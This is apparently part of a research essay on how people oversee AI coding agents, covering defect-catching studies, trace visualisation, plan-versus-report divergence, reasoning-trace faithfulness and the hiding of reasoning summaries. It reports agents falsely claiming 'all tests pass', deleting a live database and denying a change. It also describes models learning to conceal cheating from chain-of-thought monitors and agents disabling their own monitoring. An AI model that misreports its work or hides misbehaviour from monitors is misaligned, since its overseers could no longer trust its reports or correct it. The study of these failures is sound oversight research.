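Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest drop was between the first two rows. Nearly everyone checked something, but in 23 tasks participants did only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its code.

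One task shows why this wasn't enough. The agent had to write a function that added up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal the mistake, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to ask what could be wrong with this particular function. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the mistake but didn't see what it meant.

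The improvement in the second round came from better checks rather than more of them. Participants made additional checks about as often as before (92% and 91% of tasks), but they recognised 54% of the defects instead of 31%. Seeing their earlier results may have taught them what to look for, though practice could also explain some of the improvement. People rarely get this feedback on their results outside a laboratory, because unnoticed defects go unreported.

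A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent defect came directly after a visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came between them, participants fixed 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because those 11 tasks came from only six people. Overall, participants did about as well on silent defects after a visible failure (40%) as before one (39%). If the effect is real, it is a problem for people who supervise reliable agents, because they may see hundreds of correct actions between failures. By contrast, two thirds of the tasks in this experiment contained a defect.

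Participants who knew Python better fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Success rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall figures depend heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

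Participants who fixed a defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, nearly twice as long as those who missed it. They also spent a smaller share of that time typing, which is consistent with stopping to read and think. An employer who judged how well staff supervise an agent by counting clicks and keystrokes could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

In this experiment, participants checked the agent's work before hand-over, when the agent had already changed the file but nothing irreversible had happened. They could take as long as they wanted and still missed 61% of the silent defects, so someone who has to find a similar mistake in seconds is unlikely to do well.

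### A trace that people can fork

If people are poor at reading long traces and summaries can mislead them, a picture of the agent's recorded actions might work better. Yan and colleagues built a tool for this, VibeTrace, on top of the open-source coding agent OpenCode. It draws each action as a symbol in a diagram, with arrows to the actions that followed. Larger symbols mean longer actions, stronger colours mean the model used more tokens, and failed actions are red. Clicking on a symbol opens the full record of that step. The diagram grows while the agent works, so a person can follow it live.

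VibeTrace also lets people *fork* a run by returning to an earlier step and starting a new branch from there with different instructions. In the interviews, users had said that when an agent went wrong, they could either let it continue and risk spreading the mistake, or start again and lose the correct work. A fork keeps everything before the chosen step, and the diagram shows the old and new branches side by side.

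The researchers compared the diagrams with OpenCode's ordinary logs in a study of 20 people who had used coding agents. Participants answered questions that tested whether they understood what the agent had done and could find its errors. They got 95% right with the diagrams and 76% with the logs. They also responded faster with the diagrams, averaging 44.0 seconds compared with 99.7 with the logs.

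This is an unusually clear gain in both speed and accuracy, and the diagram does not rely on the agent's description of its own work. It is still a processed display, because the designers chose which properties of an action to show by colour or size. Those choices make some mistakes easier to see than others. A failed command appears in red, but the command that deleted the live database would have succeeded, so it would have looked like any other completed step.

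The comparison measured people's answers to questions, which is closer to reviewing an agent's work afterward than to intervening. It doesn't show whether someone watching the diagram grow would notice a mistake in time or choose the right step to fork from.

The benchmark results don't answer that either. Yan and colleagues tested whether VibeTrace could turn corrections into *skills*, short reusable instructions for later tasks, but a program made the corrections in place of a user. Whenever the agent's solution to a practice task failed the benchmark's tests, the program forked the run with a standard hint to look for the root cause more carefully. The agent then attempted 20 new tasks five times each. It succeeded in 68 of the 100 attempts with the skills, compared with 65 without them. The program also had test results showing every failure, while a human supervisor usually doesn't know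 when the agent has failed.

Forking can take a coding agent back to the step before a bad edit, but it can't undo a deletion on a live system, so the person still has to act before a delete command runs.

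## Which gives the truer picture of what an agent is doing?

To stop a delete command before it runs, the developer has to know what the agent is about to do, and preferably why. The action log only covers commands that have already run, so she has to rely on a plan, a reasoning trace or a running summary, and the agent's next command may not match any of them. How wrong they can be depends on how closely the display is tied to the process that picks the next action. The two were the same thing in older planning programs, but they are much more loosely connected in language models.

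### Programs that act on what they display

The goal stack is similar to the data structures in belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are well studied. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) defines beliefs as what the agent knows about the world, desires as what it wants, and intentions as what it pursues. These are the program's main data structures, and it reasons over them to decide what to do. A display that prints them is therefore accurate by construction. If the list of intentions contains "delete orders-2", the program is pursuing that deletion, because the entry causes it to.

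This makes the display accurate about the program, though the beliefs it shows can be false. If the agent in the database case were a BDI program, its beliefs would include "orders-2 is a test copy", which is false. But the developer would see that belief as a separate entry that she could check, whereas the summary "cleaning up test data" implies it only through the word "test".

An explanation can come from the same record as the raw internal state. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes a design by Harbers and colleagues in which the program logs its past beliefs, goals and actions. When someone asks about an action, the program selects the logged beliefs and goals that explain it.

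*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, which requires a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. It can also get decent coffee from Ann's office if Ann is there, or good but expensive coffee from a shop. The program stores these options as a tree, with goals at the top and actions at the bottom. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee.

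To explain why the agent fetched its own card, the program collects the goals above that action in the tree, the conditions that made the action possible or ruled out alternatives, and the agent's preferences among the options that were open. The full answer has six parts:

- it wanted kitchen coffee
- it had its own card
- a staff card was available
- Ann was not in her office
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's
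- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee

If someone asks instead why the agent used its own card *rather than a colleague's*, the explanation keeps only two parts, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. The shorter answer is as accurate as the long one because the program only removes parts and never rewrites them. Winikoff also generated 1,000 random trees and found that these contrastive explanations stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten parts.

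Entries that are accurate by construction aren't always informative. In the basic method, the program infers a preference from the choice itself, so "It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee" means little more than that it went to the kitchen when it could have gone to the shop.

A full explanation doesn't guarantee that readers get a more accurate view. Winikoff showed 104 people six scenarios involving a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Some people got full explanations, some got contrastive ones and some got none. People trusted both systems more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. In two of the scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than those who read none. The systems were trustworthy, so this doubt was misplaced. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex.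 The study measured trust and confidence but didn't test whether people could find a fault.

### How closely agents follow their written plans

A language-model agent can depart from its to-do list at any step. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how often this happens, using a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contained 355,942 tool calls in total, and 83% of the sessions used Claude Code.

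They compared the agent's stated plan, the action log and the agent's closing report. To make the three comparable, they sorted every planned step, logged action and reported claim into six types, such as reading a file, writing a file and executing a command. They then defined

*divergence* = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

*omission* = 1 − (number of logged actions that a claim refers to) / |*L*|

Here *P* is the sequence of planned steps, *L* is the sequence of logged actions, and bars around a sequence mean the number of items in it. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the most steps that occur in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Each claim in the report can match at most one logged action.

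Suppose an agent plans five steps and carries out five actions:

| | Plan | Log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the settings (READ) | Read the settings (READ) |
| 2 | Write a clean-up script (WRITE) | Search for database names (READ) |
| 3 | Try the script on a copy (EXECUTE) | Write a clean-up script (WRITE) |
| 4 | Read the result (READ) | Run the script on the live database (EXECUTE) |
| 5 | Run the script for real (EXECUTE) | Read the result (READ) |

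The longest common subsequence is READ, WRITE, EXECUTE, READ, so divergence is 1 − 4/5 = 0.2. If the agent then reports "I wrote a clean-up script and ran it", its two claims match two of the five actions, so omission is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

The example also shows a weakness in the measure. The agent skipped the trial run and went straight to the live database, which is the one departure that matters. But both runs are commands, so the measure counts the live run as the planned trial, and divergence stays low.

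In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, divergence averaged 0.36, and agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps. The 27.7% figure is rough. A language model had extracted many of the planned steps from the agents' prose, and when the researchers checked 171 of them by hand, 33 weren't in the text. These errors may push the figure up, because steps the agent never planned can be counted as abandoned. Skipped steps that the six types don't distinguish, like the trial run above, push it down.

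An agent can also have more than one plan. In 535 sessions, the agent both kept a formal task list and described its next steps in ordinary messages. The two agreed poorly, with an average score of 0.275, where 1 is a perfect match. Agents typically wrote the task list early, in terms of the user's request. They described their next steps later, after reading some code, and covered only the next few. A supervisor who watches the task list is probably looking at the older and vaguer plan.

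She also shouldn't treat every departure from it as a warning. Developers were no more likely to change or remove the agent's code after high-divergence sessions than after low-divergence ones. An agent that finds something unexpected in the code often has good reason to change course.

### One action in eleven

The closing reports referred to only 9.4% of the actions in the log. Much of the gap is due to the reports' short length. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. If each claim counts as one action, a report of that length could cover at most 7% of the log, however honest it was. Even a broad claim such as "updated all the settings files" would count as one action.

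The same applies to a second test, in which a language model read only the report and tried to list the types of action in the log. Its average score was 0.20 out of 1, but even a list of four correct actions would score only about 0.13 against a log of 59. Both results mainly measure how short the reports are, and neither is evidence that the missing actions were important.

How much the report left out depended little on what happened in the session. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A reader therefore can't tell from the amount of detail in a report whether something went wrong.

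Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports resemble the plan more than the log. They took the share of the report's steps that fit the plan, in order, and subtracted the share that fit the log. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan. Suppose the agent in the example had reported that it wrote the script, tried it on a copy, read the result and ran it for real. All four steps fit the plan, but only three fit the log, so the score is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

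Across 2,327 sessions the median score was exactly zero, so reports had no general tendency to repeat the plan. But the more an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). This relationship held after adjusting for the lengths of the plan, log and report. A developer who read the plan at the start is therefore most likely to get a misleading account of the agent's steps when the agent departed from that plan, which is when she most needs an accurate one.

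The study can't explain the drift. Training may favour coherent stories, or the model may use the plan as an outline when it writes the report. Neither would involve an intention to deceive.

### "All tests pass"

Some of the clearest errors in the reports concerned results. One agent reported "All tests pass," but it had never run the tests. Its log contained twelve actions, and the only commands among them were text searches through the test files. Another agent reported that it had uploaded its changes to the shared repository, but its log ended with a status check and contained no upload.

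Developers who rely on passing tests can't catch such a report by reading it, since "all tests pass" looks the same whether or not the agent ran anything. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that an interface could flag any claimed result that no action in the log verified.

The frequency of such claims is unknown because the measure meant to count them failed validation. The researchers asked a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim that simple matching rules couldn't classify. They then judged 99 of these claims by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts, and agreed with the model on 56% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.185, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

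In most of the disagreements, the model rated a claim as supported and the human did not. The model rated 67% of the claims as supported, while the human rated 36% that way. The researchers therefore concluded only that the model's overall estimate, that 35.3% of claims lacked support, is probably too low. The human's figure can't replace it, because the researchers chose the 99 claims to cover each kind of verdict, not to represent all reports.

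### What reasoning traces leave out

A reasoning trace comes before the action, so it may contain things that a closing report would leave out. Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Under Li and colleagues' demanding standard, the model's activations must encode what the step describes, and that encoding must help cause the answer. This is hard to test directly, so most studies plant a hint and check whether the trace mentions it.

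The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). The researchers put hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Some hints were suggestions from the user, and others were hidden in the question's metadata. A faithful trace should mention the hint in these cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). The unfaithful traces were longer than the faithful ones, so a trace that looks thorough may still be unfaithful.

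Those models date from early 2025. Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

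Young also searched the text for keywords and found that about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. Keyword matching is crude, since a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it. But someone who reads only the final answer would miss most of these acknowledgments.

Some figures make traces look less faithful than they are. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models mentioned a planted hint without prompting in only 20.7% of trials, but when asked afterwards, they confirmed noticing it in 99.4%. These figures cover all trials with a hint, including those where it made no difference to the answer. A trace can leave out an irrelevant hint and still be faithful, so the 20.7% isn't comparable with Young's results.

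### Influences that arrive through a tool

In the hint experiments, the hint is part of the question, but an agent finds much of its information in files, emails and web pages that it opens with tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this difference matters. They gave 15 models contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, each with a cue to the user's own leanings. The cue was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. Identically worded cues appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result.

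The researchers counted only cases in which the model took no side without the cue. They then measured how often an answer followed the user's preference while the trace contained no decision to do so:

*unrecorded influence* = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose trace records the decision)

If half the answers follow the cue and the trace records that decision in 60% of those cases, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the cue with no record of it in the trace.

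On all 15 models, unrecorded influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from a tool. The models included large ones from 2026, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Traces also recorded the decision less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material.

Telling the models to name the source of each piece of information narrowed the gap between messages and tools for seven models. For four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unrecorded influence from the user's own message increased.

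The agent in the database case would have got its false belief from a name or a settings file that it read with a tool. Gema and colleagues' results suggest that its trace is less likely to record that influence than the influence of the developer's instructions. The evidence is indirect, because the experiment used opinion questions and a single tool call that the researchers wrote in advance. A language model judged the traces, and a second judge found more recorded decisions for every model, but its results showed the same main pattern.

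Reading the trace also added little to reading the answer. Given both, GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 0.71 and 0.73 at identifying which answers had followed a cue, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The trace contributed at most 0.02 of that score for cues in the user's message, and no detectable amount for cues from a tool.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

Copying a hinted answer takes no working out, so the model has no need to write anything about the hint. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that hard tasks are different because of how a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, handles information:

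1. To produce each token, the model passes numbers upwards through a fixed stack of layers.
2. Information from earlier tokens can feed into later ones on the way up, but it can't move from a higher layer back to a lower one.
3. The only way back down is through the text. The model writes a token and then reads it in again at the bottom.
4. A chain of reasoning with more consecutive steps than the layers can hold must therefore pass through the text.

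A hypothetical model with 100 layers, each able to do one step, would need about ten passes for a calculation of 1,000 consecutive steps. It would write down the intermediate results between passes, so the text serves as its working memory. Korbak and colleagues add that people can usually understand this text, because models learn from human writing and tend to use words in their ordinary senses.

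They distinguish this *necessity* from *propensity*, a model's tendency to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. Propensity is less dependable because changes in training can weaken it.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark called MonitorBench, in which traces revealed less when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the reasoning that led to it. The traces in the hint experiments may therefore be close to their least revealing.

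The database case is more like the hint experiments than a hard calculation. Deleting a database takes one command, and mistaking it for a test copy takes no reasoning. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that on a hard task the trace may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning. Their argument shows that some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but not that this will include the part a supervisor needs.

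### Complete reasoning, missing causes

Emmons and colleagues tested the more hopeful side of this argument with their scores for legibility and coverage. They used difficult problems in science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and scored only the traces that had led to a correct answer. A language model did the grading. To check it, they damaged some traces on purpose, for example by removing an important step, and the scores fell as they should. The results for five models, converted to percentages, were:

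| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 scores 98% for coverage here, yet its traces mentioned only 39% of the hints that changed its answers. The two results are compatible because coverage measures whether a reader could reach the same answer from the text, while the hint experiments measure whether the text mentions one particular cause. A trace can contain a complete and valid argument for answer C without mentioning that the model chose C because of a hint.

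The legibility scores also overstate how easily people can follow the text, since participants in Bhambri and colleagues' study found R1's traces hard to follow. That study used different tasks, but text that another model can follow may still be slow for a person to read.

The five models are now more than a year old, and the trend since then is discouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model's traces reveal substantially less than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave a monitoring model the traces alone, the actions alone, or both, and asked it questions about what the agent had done. With traces alone, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter traces that often left out or weakened the evidence, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. The gap between the two models narrowed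 when Astra wrote more.

In a few tests it stayed open even for long traces. In one set of health questions, a planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its trace gave a rationale that seemed unrelated to the change. Astra's final answers in that test still cited the planted information more often than Sol's did, so the rawer text does not always reveal more.

The system card also narrows the argument from necessity. When OpenAI prevented Astra from writing any reasoning, the model could still do far more tasks than earlier models could. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. A long enough chain of steps still has to pass through the text, as Korbak and colleagues argue, but tasks must now be harder before that happens. A larger share of an agent's everyday work therefore no longer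 needs to appear in the trace.

Astra's actions were easier to monitor than Sol's, though OpenAI attributes part of that difference to flaws in the tests. A monitor with access to the traces still did much better than one limited to actions.

Many supervisors see only a summary of the text these studies examined. *Beyond Training* describes this as a deliberate safety choice for OpenAI's reasoning models. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed contained any reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters.

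### Useful without being complete

In reply to the evidence on omissions, Korbak and colleagues argue that a trace can be valuable without representing the whole reasoning process, as long as it reveals some problems that would otherwise go unnoticed.

A calculation with invented numbers supports them, but also shows a limit on what a supervisor can conclude. Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, and that the trace contains a warning sign before 40% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. If the developer sees a sign, the chance that the action is harmful rises from 1% to 29%. If she sees none, it falls only from 1% to 0.6%.

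A line in the trace about the live system is a good reason to stop the agent, but the agent may still be touching that system when no such line appears. People tend to use traces to approve an agent's work rather than to stop it. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, readers of the full trace accepted more right answers but did not reject more wrong ones.

A trace also helps only if its reader can judge it. Li and colleagues asked three models to find security flaws in computer code, and had a jury of language models label each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the trace, the model's answer and the correct answer. For the smallest model, the jury matched the human labels in 42% of cases, while always choosing the most common label would have matched 53%.

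In one case, the trace contained a false argument that a certain character hidden in a piece of text would make the program reserve too little memory for it. The jury unanimously accepted this. But that character marks the end of the text, and the instructions that measure and copy the text both stop there, so the program reserves enough memory. The jury had all the information it needed to see the mistake, so a more complete display would not have helped.

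Li and colleagues also show that a monitor can succeed for reasons unrelated to the trace. In another experiment, they planted hints that appealed to an authority. A monitor correctly separated the answers that had changed from those that hadn't, but a simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well. They conclude that faithfulness and usefulness to a monitor need separate evidence.

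### Reading the numbers inside the model

A language model computes with its activations, so they show what it is doing as accurately as a goal stack does. They are harder to read, though, because nobody assigned meanings to the numbers, and a single belief may be spread across thousands of them. In a BDI program, anyone can read an entry that means "orders-2 is a test copy", because a programmer chose that meaning.

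The raw internal state also contains far too many numbers for a supervisor to read directly. A hypothetical model with 100 layers and 10,000 numbers in each would produce a million numbers for every token, or 62 million a second at the 62 tokens a second assumed earlier. A supervisor can use them only if a program translates them first.

One common translator is a *probe*, a small program trained to recognise a particular concept from the activations. Li and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a trace contained certain steps, such as identifying a security flaw, using activations from the model as it reread its own reasoning. The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but programs given only the text did about as well. The probes may therefore have detected the content of the text rather than the computation that had led to the model's answer.

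To test whether the model used this information, the researchers cancelled the pattern one probe had found and reran the model. Its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they cancelled random patterns. This suggests the pattern had some influence, though the difference is borderline.

A light on the developer's screen that came on when a probe detected "live system" would be a processed explanation, like Anthropic's written descriptions of activations, because someone would have chosen the concept, trained the probe and decided how strong the signal must be to turn the light on. A translation of the internal numbers needs testing as much as a summary does. *Beyond Training* describes live monitoring of activations as still at the research stage.

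Better translations will become more important if models stop reasoning in words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) examines *latent* reasoning, in which a model carries its intermediate steps as internal states instead of text. It is unclear whether current methods for decoding those states recover what a written trace would have revealed. If an agent reasoned entirely this way, the action log would be the only raw record its supervisor could understand without a translation.

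## Which display is easier to manipulate?

Reports and reasoning traces can accidentally leave out important facts. They can also be biased in ways that make the agent look better than it is or serve somebody's interests. This bias can come from the model's training, the company that sells the model, the agent itself, or outsiders who control what the agent reads. Bias is worse for a supervisor than random omissions because it tends to hide the problems she is there to stop.

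### Rewarding reasoning that looks good

Companies train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on the result, making the reasoning look good doesn't raise it. But if the grader also reads the reasoning and deducts points for bad behaviour described there, the model can raise its score either by behaving better or by leaving its bad behaviour out of the reasoning.

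Suppose a coding model earns 1 point when its code passes the tests. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time and cheating passes 90% of the time. A monitor takes off 0.6 points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. On these invented numbers, the average scores are:

| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 |
| Cheating, with reasoning that mentions it | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Cheating, with reasoning that doesn't mention it | 0.9 |

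The penalty makes open cheating less attractive than honest work, but silent cheating still scores highest. A larger penalty wouldn't change that, because it applies only to open cheating. Without the penalty, both kinds of cheating would score 0.9, and the model would have no incentive to leave the evidence out.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes much the same result in practice. The researchers used one model to monitor another that was learning to solve coding tasks. The model in training often wrote openly in its reasoning that it meant to cheat, and the monitor caught far more cheating when it could read this reasoning as well as the actions. When the researchers penalized the model for reasoning that set off the monitor, it cheated less and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained.

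In the penalty experiment, the monitor read only the reasoning. The model's code changes were still visible, so the training had damaged the trace but not the record of actions.

A summary has the same problem, because the summarizer can't report evidence that the trace no longer contains. Training puts more direct pressure on the agent's closing message, since companies routinely grade what their models write for users. Training distorts the trace less than anything else the agent writes, provided that the company doesn't grade the trace too.

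### Accidental grading in 2026

In 2025, OpenAI advised companies not to put strong training pressure on reasoning, and its researchers still value readable reasoning. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) calls monitoring it an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said its models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor but warned that this might not last, and Astra's traces were indeed less informative.

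Keeping a model's reasoning out of the reward calculation has proved difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists several incidents at Anthropic. In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward calculation during the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected a smaller part of Opus 4.6's training. The post praises OpenAI for apparently avoiding the mistake, and notes that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on readable reasoning.

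OpenAI then discovered that it had made the same mistake. Using a scanner it had built to detect this kind of grading, it found that graders had read the reasoning in parts of the training of several recent models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores. A monitor's ability to detect misbehaviour, as measured by a metric from Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability*, also stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

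The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI that the harm was probably small, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare events. Suppose a model mentions a troubling goal in 0.1% of the attempts that an affected grader scores, and the grader marks down only those. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so this would happen about once in 67,000 attempts. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) That is too rare to change an average score, but training runs are so large that the model might still learn not to mention such goals. The reviewer puts the chance of this kind of effect at roughly 3%.

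Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the size of the training runs is a commercial secret. Redwood Research judges that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively. It also warns against focusing too much on this one mistake. Training on final answers can also change the reasoning, and a new model trained on an older model's text can pick up its habits. The trace could therefore become less informative even if no grader ever saw it.

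### What paying customers can see

The three largest American AI companies all show a summary in place of the trace, even to programmers who pay to build their own software on the models:

- **OpenAI** does not provide the raw reasoning, according to its guide *Reasoning models*, which covers models up to GPT-5.5. Programmers can request a summary, but for the latest models they may first have to verify their organisation. Vercel, a company that hosts web software, documents the same kind of request for GPT-6 Astra.
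- **Anthropic** has no setting that returns the raw reasoning, according to its documentation page *Thinking*. A different model writes the summaries, and on recent models even these stay hidden unless the programmer asks for them. The reason given is "preventing misuse".
- **Google** returns only summaries, and programmers have to switch them on. Google gives no reason for this in its guide.

All three charge for the full reasoning, including the part customers can't read. They can also send an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the customer's software returns with the next request. The trace may therefore pass through the supervisor's own computer in a form she can't read.

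Models with downloadable weights are an exception, because they usually expose their reasoning. A user in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* points out that OpenAI's own gpt-oss does. Some large customers may also have private arrangements, since AWS's older page *Extended thinking* tells customers who want Claude 4's full reasoning to contact their account team.

The summaries can at least arrive while the model is working. Google sends them in instalments, and Anthropic describes the added delay as minimal. Anthropic is also testing a setting that hides the reasoning but shows the short progress updates some models write between tool calls. These are convenient for someone with little time, but each is the model's own account of what it is doing. In the database case, an update would probably read "clearing old test data".

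A summary can also be missing. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists several reasons a summary may be empty, including that the model did too little reasoning. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, JD42 reported that one setting had stopped returning any text. A supervisor could easily take an empty panel to mean that there was nothing to report.

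### Should companies hide the trace?

The best argument for hiding raw traces is that if customers read them, a company would be tempted to train the model to keep them polite, tidy and free of embarrassing remarks. OpenAI suggests having a separate model prepare a version for users, so that the original can stay as it is.

Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold raw reasoning. A competitor can train a cheaper model on a strong model's reasoning, a practice called distillation. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* notes that OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models. There is also a safety argument, since unrestricted reasoning may contain dangerous material that the model leaves out of its answer.

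But users can't check a summary if they can't see the trace. When OpenAI hid the trace of its o1 model and showed a summary instead in September 2024, the software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called this a big step backwards for people who build software on these models and need to know how the models handled a request. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* adds that customers have no tools for measuring how faithful the summaries are. Companies also have an interest in summaries that make their models look competent. A customer couldn't tell if a company slanted its summaries, though the incentive alone isn't evidence that any company does.

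A person who has seconds to act probably loses little if the trace is hidden. She couldn't finish reading it, and in the experiments with readers, people who saw full traces caught few additional errors. An investigator loses more afterwards, as does a business that wants to run its own monitor on the reasoning. An unpressured trace mainly benefits the company, which can read it. It helps the supervisor only if the company monitors the trace and warns her.

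*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* proposes a compromise in which businesses that use AI in critical work get full traces, and safety researchers and regulators get enough access to do their jobs. Auditors could then compare a sample of traces with their summaries and publish how often the summaries left out something important. There would still be some pressure to make traces presentable, but far less than if every customer could read them.

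### Checking the agent's word

An agent writes both its trace and its closing message, but the message is easier to shape because the agent doesn't use it as working memory. On hard tasks it does use the trace this way, so it would do worse if it left everything out. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had falsely denied making a change, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This is a good reason to check self-reports against logs.

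Such a check can be quick if the supervisor knows what to look for. If the agent in the database case reported that it had touched only test data, the developer could search the log for the live server's address without rereading the agent's reasoning.

### Websites designed to mislead

Outsiders can distort a display without access to it, by controlling what the agent reads. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* tested this with dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The researchers built 16 imitation shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised recordings of OpenAI's web agent, Operator, on the other eight. They could skip the rest of a recording to show they disagreed with the agent, and letting it play counted as approval.

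| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked boxes | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Optional registration that looked compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Average of all 16 | 72% | 85% |

Supervision raised the rate of avoiding the manipulation in ten of the 16 tasks and lowered it in two. In the other four, everyone avoided the manipulation both with and without supervision, but the paper counts these as improved too, for a total of 14. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the figures for single tasks are rough.

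Some of this success is due to Operator. In earlier tests without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five, which are listed in the table. Supervisors avoided those five only 54% of the time on average, compared with at least 91% for each of the rest. People did worst on the tasks where the agent had stopped to ask, although they still did better than when they worked alone (33%).

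Supervising also made people less aware of the manipulation. They reported noticing none in 66% of tasks, up from 59%. They could still avoid it by ending the task as soon as something surprised them.

Dividing their attention between the written plan and the live browser encouraged this, and some people followed only the plan. The display showed what the agent was doing but not why, and 13 of the 22 had to guess its reasons. Several looked only at the product or browser tab that the agent had chosen and never saw the alternatives. Someone who watches only where the agent clicks sees only what the agent has selected, even though a live screen may seem like the rawest view.

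The agents' reasoning probably wouldn't have warned supervisors in most tasks. The researchers also ran six agents without supervisors and examined the reasons the agents gave. No agent recognised the manipulation in more than six of the 16 tasks. In one example, an agent based on GPT-4o ticked a box accepting personalised advertising because it believed this was required to subscribe to a video creator. A faithful trace of that belief would have misled the reader too, and so would an accurate summary of the trace.

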